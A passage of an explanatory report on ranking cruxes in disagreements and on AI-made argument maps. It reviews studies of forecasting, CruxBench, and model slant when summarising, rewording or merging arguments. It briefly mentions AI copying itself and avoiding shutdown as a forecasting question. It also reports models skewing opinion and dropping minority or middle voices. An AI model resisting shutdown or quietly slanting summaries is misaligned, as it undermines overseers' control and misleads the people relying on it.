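| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
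| Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The median sceptic was in Ben's position with regard to the safety researchers and would not have moved at all. Some popular topics were also worthless as cruxes, such as economic growth and whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before release.

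The measure weights each shift by its probability, so alarming events that people consider unlikely score low. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first, but gave such incidents only a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are worth watching for, even though they are poor candidates for research.

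### Would the answer bring people closer together?

A question can be informative without reducing a disagreement. Ana and Ben are 0.5 apart. If the trial shows a fall, Ana moves to 0.5 and the gap shrinks to 0.3. If it doesn't, Ana moves to 0.1 and the gap grows to 0.7. If both results are equally likely, the expected gap is still 0.5.

The institute therefore uses a separate measure, the value of discrimination. It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they would disagree after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A positive value means they should expect to disagree less once they learn the answer, which makes the question a convergent crux, while a negative value makes it a divergent one. The institute uses a logarithmic scale, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 16%.

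Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an almost perfect convergent crux with two invented people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Once 2030 arrives, nearly all of their disagreement disappears. The example is very close to Sabien's double crux.

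None of the real questions came close to that. The best convergent crux was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

There may have been better questions that nobody thought of. But the sceptics' low estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe they are more than 10% likely to later raise that estimate above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

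Much of the disagreement was also about what would happen after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments, and events in the next few years are unlikely to settle that difference.

### Do interviews produce better questions?

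The institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a way of finding valuable questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each interviewee for a chain of events that would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely given the earlier ones. Such a chain is one path through a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of later events.

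The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters scored all of them, spending about a minute on each, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They also scored ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due later, the interview-based questions were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

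The comparison's design favoured the interview questions. People choose questions on forecasting websites for many reasons, but rarely to find signs of human extinction. The shortlist of interview questions also depended partly on quick scores from the same eight superforecasters. Although the interview questions for 2030 scored nine times as high as the website questions, they averaged only about 1.2% of the maximum value.

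One person could also have a large effect on an average. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work. Its value averaged 3.6% of the maximum, mainly because its value for one superforecaster was 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The scenario therefore accounted for half of their original 0.1% estimate (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%). The average for the other seven people was about 0.5%.

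McCaslin and colleagues also tried a shortcut, asking five people who had worked closely with the concerned experts to predict which questions those experts would find informative. For questions about 2030, the predictions correlated negatively with the experts' own scores. A question drawn at random from the bottom half of the list scored second highest with the experts. The correlation is unreliable because only four to six experts answered each question, but it is another reason to ask people about their own cruxes rather than have another person or a model guess them.

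The council couldn't add up the values of several questions, because two events may provide the same information. Seven of the superforecasters therefore estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of four events happening or not. On average, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as they did at the time if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. These estimates are a better guide than four separate scores, but the number of combinations doubles with each added event.

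### Using market prices as a measure

Both studies depend on people predicting how they would react to news, and nobody will know how accurate those predictions were until the questions for 2030 are settled. CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues released in September 2026, measures how beliefs change when the news arrives. It takes its main questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and treats the market price of an outcome as its probability.

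Prices cannot supply all the numbers in the formula. Once a crux has come out one way, nobody can see what the price would have been otherwise, and nobody knows what the market thought of the crux beforehand. Dai and colleagues therefore score the change that did happen. If the price was *p* before the crux was settled and *p′* afterwards, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability has moved from another:

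KL = p′ log₂ (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

Ana's numbers show why this works:

| Result of the trial | Ana's new estimate | Reduction in entropy | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fall | 0.5 | −0.119 | 0.126 |
| Sales don't fall | 0.1 | 0.412 | 0.168 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

Both methods average 0.147 bits, which is the value of the trial. But the reduction in entropy is negative when Ana learns something that makes the outcome less certain. The KL score is never negative and usually varies less from case to case. A single score isn't the value of that crux, because it covers only one of the two possible results. The average over many cruxes is a fair estimate provided that prices don't drift predictably up or down, and they didn't in about 2,100 before-and-after pairs.

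The benchmark has 293 main questions. For each, a model received up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that events should settle within a window of up to 30 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the news to find out whether and when the crux had been settled, and human checkers agreed with it 93% of the time. The score compares the average price in the 24 hours before the crux was settled with the average in the 24 hours after. Cruxes that nobody could settle scored zero.

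| Source of the crux | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Five other models | 0.009–0.012 |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| Best moment in the window, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the first three models scored significantly better than a random moment. Prices moved by an average of 2.7 percentage points around the events in Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, compared with 1.9 points at random moments. The hindsight score is too strict a target, because the biggest price movement often comes from a surprise that nobody could have asked about in advance. One reason for the low scores is that 64% of cruxes came out as "no" because the event never happened, which often gives traders little new information.

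The models' scores correlated at 0.90 with a general index of their capabilities, so stronger models released since then may do better. However, the ranking changed when Dai and colleagues used the reduction in entropy instead of the KL score. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from last place to fourth, and no model did significantly better than chance. The KL score is probably more reliable, but 293 questions are too few to separate models whose scores are this close.

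A more practical test is whether the cruxes help anyone predict the main event. Dai and colleagues had three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, make forecasts with and without a crux and its answer. They measured error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from each of the eight models reduced it at least slightly, and those from higher-scoring models tended to help more.

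GPT-5.4 was an exception because it had the third-highest score, but its cruxes helped only a little. Many of its best-scoring cruxes were about public announcements instead of actions, and an announcement can move a market without revealing much about what will happen.

The forecasters in this test also knew the answer to the crux before it would have been available. The test therefore shows that the answers were useful, but it doesn't show that naming a crux helps someone who still has to wait for the answer.

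### Why exact wording matters

One of the market questions was "Will any of the stolen Louvre jewels be returned by December 31?" Thieves had taken the jewels on 19 October 2025. On 25 October the French authorities announced that they had arrested two suspects, and the price rose from about 0.24 to 0.43. Three of the models had proposed these cruxes:

| Model | Crux | KL score in bits |
|---|---|---|
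| Claude Opus 4.6 | Will police publicly identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November? | 0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Will the authorities arrest and charge a suspect by 15 November? | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Will the authorities recover any of the jewels by 15 November? | 0.0002 |

The first two are nearly the same question, but the authorities did not charge anyone until four days after the arrests, and the market had already reacted by then. DeepSeek's crux lost almost all of its score because it required a charge.

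In one respect this undervalues DeepSeek's crux. On 21 October, when the window opened, it would have been very useful to know that the police would soon charge someone. CruxBench measures what people learn at the moment a crux is settled, so it gives a low score to a question whose answer becomes clear gradually. That makes sense for choosing which announcement to wait for, but a council planning a trial should care more about everything it would learn over the whole trial.

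Small differences in wording are common. Dai and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar cruxes that both specified a number, such as a minimum price. The numbers differed in 84% of these pairs, and in 24% one crux came out as "yes" and the other as "no".

"Will sales fall during the trial?" has the same problem. The council would have to specify which shops it means, which months it will compare and how big a fall counts. If the threshold is a fall of 30%, the answer will probably be "no" and few people will learn much from it. If any fall counts, a rainy spring could produce a "yes". Ana and Ben should agree on the wording before the trial starts, because otherwise either could dismiss an unwelcome result.

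### What these measures can't capture

For a crux to be valuable, somebody has to be able to find out the answer to it. Dai and colleagues examined 50 cruxes that nobody could settle, and found that half could not be settled because the necessary data were unavailable or not detailed enough. Similarly, a trial closure would not settle the question if nobody had recorded the shops' sales beforehand.

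The main question also needs an answer that events will reveal, and "Should the city close its centre?" doesn't have one. Ana's 0.147 bits are about shop sales, so they don't show whether the trial is a crux for Ana's view of the closure. Suppose Ana would oppose the closure only if the chance of a lasting fall in sales rose above 0.6. Neither result would raise Ana's estimate that high, so the trial would be informative without being a crux. Someone whose estimate was just below their own limit might change sides after a much smaller shift. The council could also ask residents how likely a lasting fall would have to be to change their minds.

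It is also hard to know what caused a change in price. CruxBench credits the whole change to the crux, although other news may have arrived on the same day. In another example, traders were betting on whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. When the group announced its return, four different cruxes each scored 0.502 bits because the announcement settled all of them. Some were much vaguer than others, and one was only whether the group or its members would make any public statement about their plans. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the effect of unrelated news, but it can't show which wording deserved the credit.

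People's own estimates have a related problem. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have treated each event as a sign of what kind of world they would be living in, as well as a cause of what came next. For example, a new law on AI safety might reduce the danger but also be a sign that it had grown. Similarly, if poor sales during the trial would raise Ana's estimate, the council should ask whether she would blame the closure or a weak local economy.

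A market price also combines everyone's beliefs into one number. If the same news made half the traders more confident and the other half less, the price might not move. CruxBench can therefore find questions that matter to a market as a whole, but finding a double crux requires separate estimates from each side.

None of these measures work for disagreements about values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast and classifies their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A moral premise, such as that health matters more than drivers' convenience, has no result for the formula to weight.

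The council could instead ask whether most residents will put health first in a survey next year. That question has an answer, but it would matter only to residents who give weight to their neighbours' opinions. If the council ranked its cruxes by value of information, the ranking would omit those about values, even if they divided Ana and Ben most, so the council would have to list them separately.

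## How can an AI-made map leave out or slant positions?

People can't rank a crux that the map leaves out. A map can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because its slant depends on how its makers choose the root question, collect the arguments, merge similar ones, and word and order them. When AI agents make these choices, the people who use the map may see only the finished version.

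### The root question

Suppose the council asks "How should the city make its centre healthier?" instead of whether to close the centre to private cars. Nobody's opinion changes, but the map does:

| Claim | Under "Should the city close its centre to private cars?" | Under "How should the city make its centre healthier?" |
|---|---|---|
| The city should close its centre | The only answer | One of several answers |
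| The air will be cleaner | Supports the closure together with the priority of health | Supports the closure alone |
| Health matters more than drivers' convenience | Half of the case for the closure | Vanishes, because the question assumes it |
| Shops will lose customers | Attacks the closure | Vanishes, because it isn't about health |
| Shops in similar cities kept theirs | Attacks the claim about shops | Vanishes along with the claim it attacked |
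| The city should run cleaner buses | No obvious place | A rival answer |

The map now includes alternatives to the closure but no objections to it, and the double crux between the resident and the shopkeeper is gone. A careful mapmaker could keep the claim about shops as a side effect, but an agent asked about health has little reason to raise it. Keeping the centre unchanged no longer counts as an answer. However, the new question does allow cleaner buses as an answer, and they might improve the air without hurting trade.

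Framing affects people's judgments too. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes a 1997 experiment on the Ku Klux Klan's right to express its views. Participants showed different levels of tolerance depending on whether the issue was presented as one of free speech or public safety.

Models respond similarly to framing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested seven models with questions that contained political assumptions, and all seven shifted their answers towards the position those assumptions implied. Framing can affect even answers to factual questions. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), the framing of patients' questions affected what models said about medical treatments, and the estimated effect was 2.5 times as large in multi-turn conversations as in single questions. That is a concern for debates between agents, which have many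 turns.

The council could let each side write its preferred root question, have the agents draw a map for each question, and keep any claim that appears in either map. It could also choose a question that allows for doing nothing, such as "What, if anything, should the city do about cars in its centre?" None of these studies tested either remedy, but comparing two maps would at least show which claims depend on the question.

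### Which arguments do models produce?

AI models can give a narrow range of answers even to a fair question. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* with essays on the same questions by GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in the same debate largely overlapped.

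An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of fixed size, *m*, which was at most five. If the group has *n* arguments and *d* of the others match this one, the probability is:

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

For example, if one of nine writers shares an argument with one other writer, the argument is unique to the first writer in half of the samples of five that include that writer (35 of 70). Averaged over all arguments, this share was 65.3% for the human writers and 3.4% for the models.

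The comparison probably widens that gap, because a newspaper that invites people to a debate is likely to choose writers who disagree, and because the researchers used only one representative argument from each model, which left out the model's more unusual ones. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it extends to supporting arguments. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models also tended to make general points rather than cite specific cases.

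One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop trying to eliminate every germ. Two of the nine human writers agreed. Others wrote about advertising, religious purification and differences between cultures, none of which appeared among the models' main arguments.

The simplest remedy is to ask one model for a set of essays that differ as much as possible. This is how many of the distinct human arguments it recovered:

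| Source of the varied essays | Human arguments recovered |
|---|---|
| One model | 50–55% |
| Five models together | 73.9% |
| Five models, arguments made by several writers | 98.1% |
| Five models, arguments made by only one writer | 67.8% |

Pooling models therefore works very well for common arguments but still misses about a third of the rare ones. Variety alone is also a poor sign of coverage. Gemini's varied arguments were unique more often than the human writers' arguments, yet Gemini recovered only 55% of the human ones. Some of its extra arguments may have been good ones that no writer made.

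A council that wants maps from several models should choose models that differ. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write about 107 policy proposals before the Swedish election. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large took similar positions. ChatGPT was more often neutral, and Grok 4.3 differed most on topics such as migration and crime. A model's positions are only an indirect guide to the arguments it would put on a map, but maps from the first four models might well have the same gaps.

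A map can also lose unusual arguments when a model picks the best ones. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, and all six preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, in 59% to 75% of debates. Filtering by such scores would remove much of what the varied prompts had added.

### Whose arguments are missing?

Missing arguments matter more if they mostly come from the same people. When US government agencies propose a rule, anyone can send in comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked five models how 558 proposed rules should change, then compared the answers with 43,371 claims from real comments. They also had the models answer as seven personas, such as a labor union and an industry representative, and pooled the results.

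| Model and method | Model's claims that a commenter also made | Commenters' claims that the model also made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 with personas | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 with facts from comments on other rules | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with personas | 32.5% | 45.6% |

In four of the five models, the large gain from personas in the last column came mostly from writing three to six times as many claims, and the share that matched a real comment hardly rose. A claim that matches no submitted comment can still be good, but it is weak evidence of what a union or a company thinks.

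The researchers also measured how often the models agreed with each group of commenters. When a model and a commenter made claims about the same thing, a judge labelled the claims as the same or opposing. Agreement was the share labelled the same. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with government commenters 47% of the time and with unions 26%. GPT-5 was much more even, agreeing with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, but the models agreed with unions even less than those commenters did. One reason is that about three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

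The models were also milder than the public. They opposed a proposal outright in 5.1% of their claims, while people did so in 30.4% of theirs. GPT-5 mini based 0.8% of its claims on personal experience, compared with 5.8% for people. In the car debate, a shopkeeper imagined by a model might ask for a longer consultation and an exemption for deliveries, while many real shopkeepers would reject the proposal outright. The map would then show disagreement only over the details.

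Spangher and colleagues conclude that "the missing ingredient is information, not instruction", but their test only partly supports this. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules made its claims more realistic, but it then covered fewer of the commenters' claims. The council can get information more directly by interviewing shopkeepers and bus drivers and giving the agents the transcripts. The agents could then add to what people said instead of guessing it. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so current models may guess better.

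### Merging similar claims

Even real opinions may not reach the map after they are collected. Suppose someone objects that some disabled people can't reach the clinic without driving. The software merges this with the claim about shops into "Fewer people will come to the centre", which seems reasonable because it covers both. The trade figures then attack the merged claim and, under Dung's rules, the closure stands. If the software had kept the two objections apart, nothing would have attacked the one about the clinic, and the closure would have been rejected.

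*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries represent unusual opinions. Eighteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised up to 300 opinions on each of ten topics. To find the minority opinions, software turned each opinion into numbers representing its meaning, then compared how closely other opinions clustered around it with how closely they clustered around its neighbours. The most isolated opinions counted as a minority, even if the people who gave them were on the popular side. For example, one person supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race.

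A small model trained on people's ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Minority opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, compared with a gap of 0.001 when the researchers split the opinions at random. The gap for minority opinions is small, but it appeared in every model tested.

It could also be partly an artefact of the scoring. The scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's, and it may have trouble recognising an unusual opinion even when the summary includes it. Any summary also has to leave something out, and rare opinions are the obvious ones to drop. Leaving them out of a map is harder to justify, because an extra branch takes up little space.

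On two of the topics, 1,000 people also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Those who said yes were less well represented too, by up to 0.08 on tariffs. But this group overlapped by less than 10% with the people the software had picked out, so a designer who protects only the opinions that software flags as unusual will miss many people who feel outnumbered.

The safest way to merge claims is to keep the originals under the merged version, with links to people's own words. If two different objections have been merged, a reader can then see that an answer to one doesn't answer the other.

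### Space and wording

Several models have shifted opinions in a particular direction when rewriting them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Gemma 3 12B rewrote people's posts about feminism, and its versions were systematically more favourable to feminism. Repeated rewriting can also upset the balance between arguments. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed a text about a controversial university speaker through a long chain of AI retellings. All four considerations in the text survived, but readers' ratings of its balance fell from 6.5 to 4.5 out of 7, and safety concerns seemed more important to them. Their position on the speaker did not change significantly, though they were less confident in it. A mapping system would normally rewrite a claim only a few times, so the distortion should be smaller.

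*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found less political bias overall in AI summaries of news articles than in the articles themselves, but the results varied by topic. Neutral articles about gender and diversity got a left-leaning summary 14% of the time and a right-leaning one 3% of the time, so checking for slant on one topic may reveal little about slant on another.

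Two large experiments tested whether slanted but factual text changes readers' views. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read accounts of a strike and a student protest, written by Wikipedia's editors or by GPT-4o, and then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on debated health issues, with or without an AI summary.

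| Text | Compared with | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ordinary account | Wikipedia | 0.14 towards liberal views |
| GPT-4o's account with a liberal framing | Wikipedia | 0.28 towards liberal views |
| GPT-4o's account with a conservative framing | Wikipedia | 0.13 towards conservative views |
| AI search summary that stresses benefits | No summary | 0.25 in favour |
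| AI search summary that stresses harms | No summary | 0.27 against |

These effects are small. GPT-4o's ordinary account moved the average opinion by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Wikipedia is also not a perfectly neutral standard. But a shared map would push all its readers in the same direction, which could matter in a close vote.

Giving each side equal space can also mislead readers about how many people hold each view. If 95 people support the closure and five oppose it, two columns of equal length make opinion look evenly divided. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested AI summaries of online discussions with 144 participants. According to *First Impressions* (2026), the summaries made polarised discussions look balanced, but showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made people conform more to the majority. The council could give every argument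 the space it needs and show the vote counts only after people have read the arguments.

Asking a model to reword claims neutrally may help a little. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), neutral versions of headlines made conservative readers more receptive without putting off liberal ones. But the models' estimates of how well their rewording would work were too high, so people from each side should judge whether a label is fair.

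### Order

An AI summary of a long debate may leave out people who spoke in the middle. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They gave each summary to a different model, which tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said. Speakers scored higher when the reconstruction was closer to their original speech, and scored zero if the summary left them out.

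The simplest remedy failed. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, and with GPT-5 it lowered the scores throughout the debate. Working in stages helped more. The model first summarised each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined the material under each heading and wrote the final summary from that. The published regression coefficients imply these scores:

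| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Speakers in the middle gained, and part of that gain came from those who spoke first. The study of opinion summaries found no effect of order with GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B, even with 1,000 comments. This may be because its comments were short and didn't need to be attributed to anyone. The choice of model matters too, since GPT-5 was also the least affected in the parliamentary study.

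Working in stages did not remove political differences in coverage. The Claude models covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully than speeches by other parties. Phi-4 did the same, but this showed only once it stopped leaving out most of the speakers in the middle. The difference came mainly from omitting other parties' points rather than inventing them, so checking every sentence of such a summary for accuracy would not reveal it.

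Order can also affect readers. In the search experiment, a summary that stressed harms shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries that stressed benefits, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Position may matter less than wording. In a test of Gemma 4 with 13 items, *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that a document's wording influenced the model about four times as much as its position did. A website could vary which side comes first from one reader to the next so that the same side doesn't benefit every time, though this wouldn't remove the effect on any one reader.

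### Letting the parties correct the map

Readers can use links from claims to sources to check the claims on the map, but not to find missing ones. To find omissions, the council needs to start from each person's contribution and look for it on the map. The reconstruction method from the parliamentary study does roughly this. Three experts who checked a sample of its extractions judged 96% of them correct, so software could flag the people whose points seem to be missing.

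Those people could say whether the map includes their argument, whether it words the argument fairly, and whether their argument has been merged with a different one. The Habermas Machine gives some reason to expect this to help, since its statements gave minority positions more weight after group members criticised the first draft.

Each side should be free to correct its own arguments but not to delete the other side's. The shopkeeper could replace "Shops will lose customers" with "My customers come by car and will go to the retail park instead", and the resident could then answer the more specific claim.

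Only people who know about the map can correct it. If the council consults residents and shopkeepers but nobody who depends on a car to reach the clinic, both groups may approve a map that leaves out the objections of people who do. The council could show the draft to people who took no part in making it, starting with those the closure would affect most, and ask them what is missing.

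## Do AI-made maps improve people's understanding?

Even a map that everyone accepts as fair is only useful if people are better off for reading it. There are four possible benefits, and each needs its own test:

- People like the tool.
- They can recall the arguments on each side.
- They can state the other side's view so well that its holders accept the description.
- They make better decisions or forecasts.

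People can get one benefit without the others. In the charity experiments, for example, participants preferred having a facilitator even though it did not measurably improve agreement.

### Checking a model's reasoning on a diagram

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI-made argument map with text that gave the same reasons. GPT-5.4 mapped the premises, intermediate conclusions and objections behind an answer to a puzzle. The software presented this reasoning either as text with headings and bullet points or as an interactive diagram. The diagram's boxes contained only a few keywords, but readers could hover over them to see the full text.

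The 204 participants each attempted 15 puzzles. About half the participants got verbal puzzles, such as working out from a list of sightings when somebody could have gone to the park. The others got visual puzzles, where they had to find the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Participants gave an answer, read the model's reasons and could then change their answer. In five of the 15 puzzles, those reasons were for a wrong answer.

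| Difference between diagram and text, in percentage points | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles only | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer from the model | −14 | −20 | Not significant |
| Found the right answer when the model's was wrong | +13 | +18 | −23 |
| Rejected a right answer from the model | Not significant | Not significant | +19 |

On verbal puzzles, the diagram helped people catch the model's mistakes. The effect was modest (0.7 fewer wrong answers accepted out of five), appeared only on hard puzzles, and was concentrated among people who said they enjoy thinking hard. The overall share of sound decisions, which includes the ten puzzles where the model was right, did not rise significantly.

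On visual puzzles, the diagram made people's decisions worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that it gave people a false sense of understanding, since they spent less time on each puzzle (28 seconds instead of 37) and found the diagram more helpful than text. But the main change was that people rejected more right answers, which doesn't look like too much trust. They may have found it hard to relate an abstract diagram to the shapes.

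A policy argument is more like a verbal puzzle than a visual one, so the result is mildly encouraging for argument maps. But users were less satisfied with the diagram on verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on visual puzzles, where it did harm. A council that chose a format by asking residents which they liked could therefore choose a less helpful one.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also found that people check reasoning better in a structured format. In the study, 125 students each checked ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four randomly assigned formats. The solutions were prepared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nine contained a deliberate error.

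| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The second column is better evidence because students had to say where the error was. All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures, but they did not differ significantly in how well students judged the solutions. The three formats also shared features such as a problem summary and coloured variables, which may explain much of the gain. Similarly, an outline worked about as well as a map for students' memory.

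In *Vis-CoT* (Pather and Krasniqi, 2025), people could delete faulty steps from a graph of a model's reasoning and add their own premises. The final answers were up to 24 percentage points more accurate than the model's unaided answers. This shows that people can use a graph to correct a model, but not what they learned from the graph.

### Working on questions without an answer key

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested an interactive map on a more open-ended task, developing a research proposal. In their tool, Perspectra, AI experts from different fields discuss the proposal in forum threads. Users can bring a particular expert into a thread, ask one to disagree, or open a map that labels each post as an issue, claim, support, rebuttal or question. Eighteen researchers, from undergraduates to a postdoc, spent 30 minutes on a proposal with Perspectra and 30 minutes on one in a group chat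 with AI agents.

Participants revised their proposals 5.4 times on average with Perspectra and 2.2 times with the chat. GPT-5 scored the versions from before and after each session. Clarity and feasibility improved significantly more with Perspectra, but the gain in overall quality was not significantly larger (0.90 points compared with 0.66, on a seven-point scale). The researchers compared GPT-5's scores with human ratings only for the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated pairs of proposals, where the two are most likely to agree.

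This experiment can't separate the effect of the map from the effects of the threads, the choice of experts or the agents' greater readiness to disagree. Participants most valued replying to agents, choosing experts and the forum layout. The study also didn't test whether participants understood the arguments better.

The *GroundWork* and *ArgsBase* studies had no comparison group. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts arguments from documents and sorts their parts into Toulmin's six elements. The user builds an argument from these parts on an editable graph. The model can suggest additions, which are added to the argument only if the user accepts them.

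One of their worked examples shows how this could help. A researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug benefits patients, and the system finds 16 points in favour and four against. Sorting the points by source shows that 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. The argument depends on an assumption, unstated in any of the papers, that results in mice carry over to people. The graph shows this assumption in its own box, marked as inferred, so the researcher can question it directly.

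The example is plausible, but Vink and colleagues wrote it themselves. They evaluated the system by giving hour-long guided demonstrations to four professionals, including a lawyer and an immunologist. The four saw value in keeping arguments linked to their sources, but nobody measured whether the system improved their work.

In *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), 12 people discussed a question with two AI agents, based on Command R and Llama 3.3 70B. A third agent moderated, and a fourth maintained a summary, lists of agreements and open questions, and an argument map. All 12 participants said the tool was easy to use and helped them consider several perspectives, and 11 wanted to use something like it again. One found the tool's other panels easier to understand than the map, and one complained that the agents sometimes seemed to side with the user.

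The map in ArgsBase may also be too simple to show a disagreement. The prompt that produces it covers claims and the premises that support them, but not attacks on those claims. A claim that shops will lose customers could therefore appear on the map without a link showing that it counts against the closure.

### Learning both sides of a dispute

Some experiments have tested what people learn about public disputes, but with chatbots and discussion bots instead of maps. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) asked 194 people to research a topic, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they explained their own position.

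An experiment on maps could use the same test but ask people to include everything they know, even if they have already said it. This would measure recall better. In the original test, most participants did not repeat the arguments they had given earlier, so the researchers could count only new ones.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments, the second with 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot contributed arguments that nobody had mentioned. People in those groups used a wider range of arguments, even when they knew the bot was an AI. This is good evidence that an AI can bring neglected arguments into a discussion, but repeating an argument minutes after reading it is easier than recalling it later.

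It is harder still to state an opponent's view so that the opponent accepts it. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but only after eight weeks, and they did not use an AI-made map. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) comes close to testing this skill because some participants argued against their own position with an AI. Polarization fell more at first among those who defended their own position, while the benefits of arguing for the other side appeared later. However, the study measured attitudes, and people can feel more warmly towards their opponents without describing their views any more accurately.

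| Outcome | Evidence from AI-made maps and graphs | Evidence from other AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the tool | Usually positive, but misleading in *Graphionale* | Positive for facilitators |
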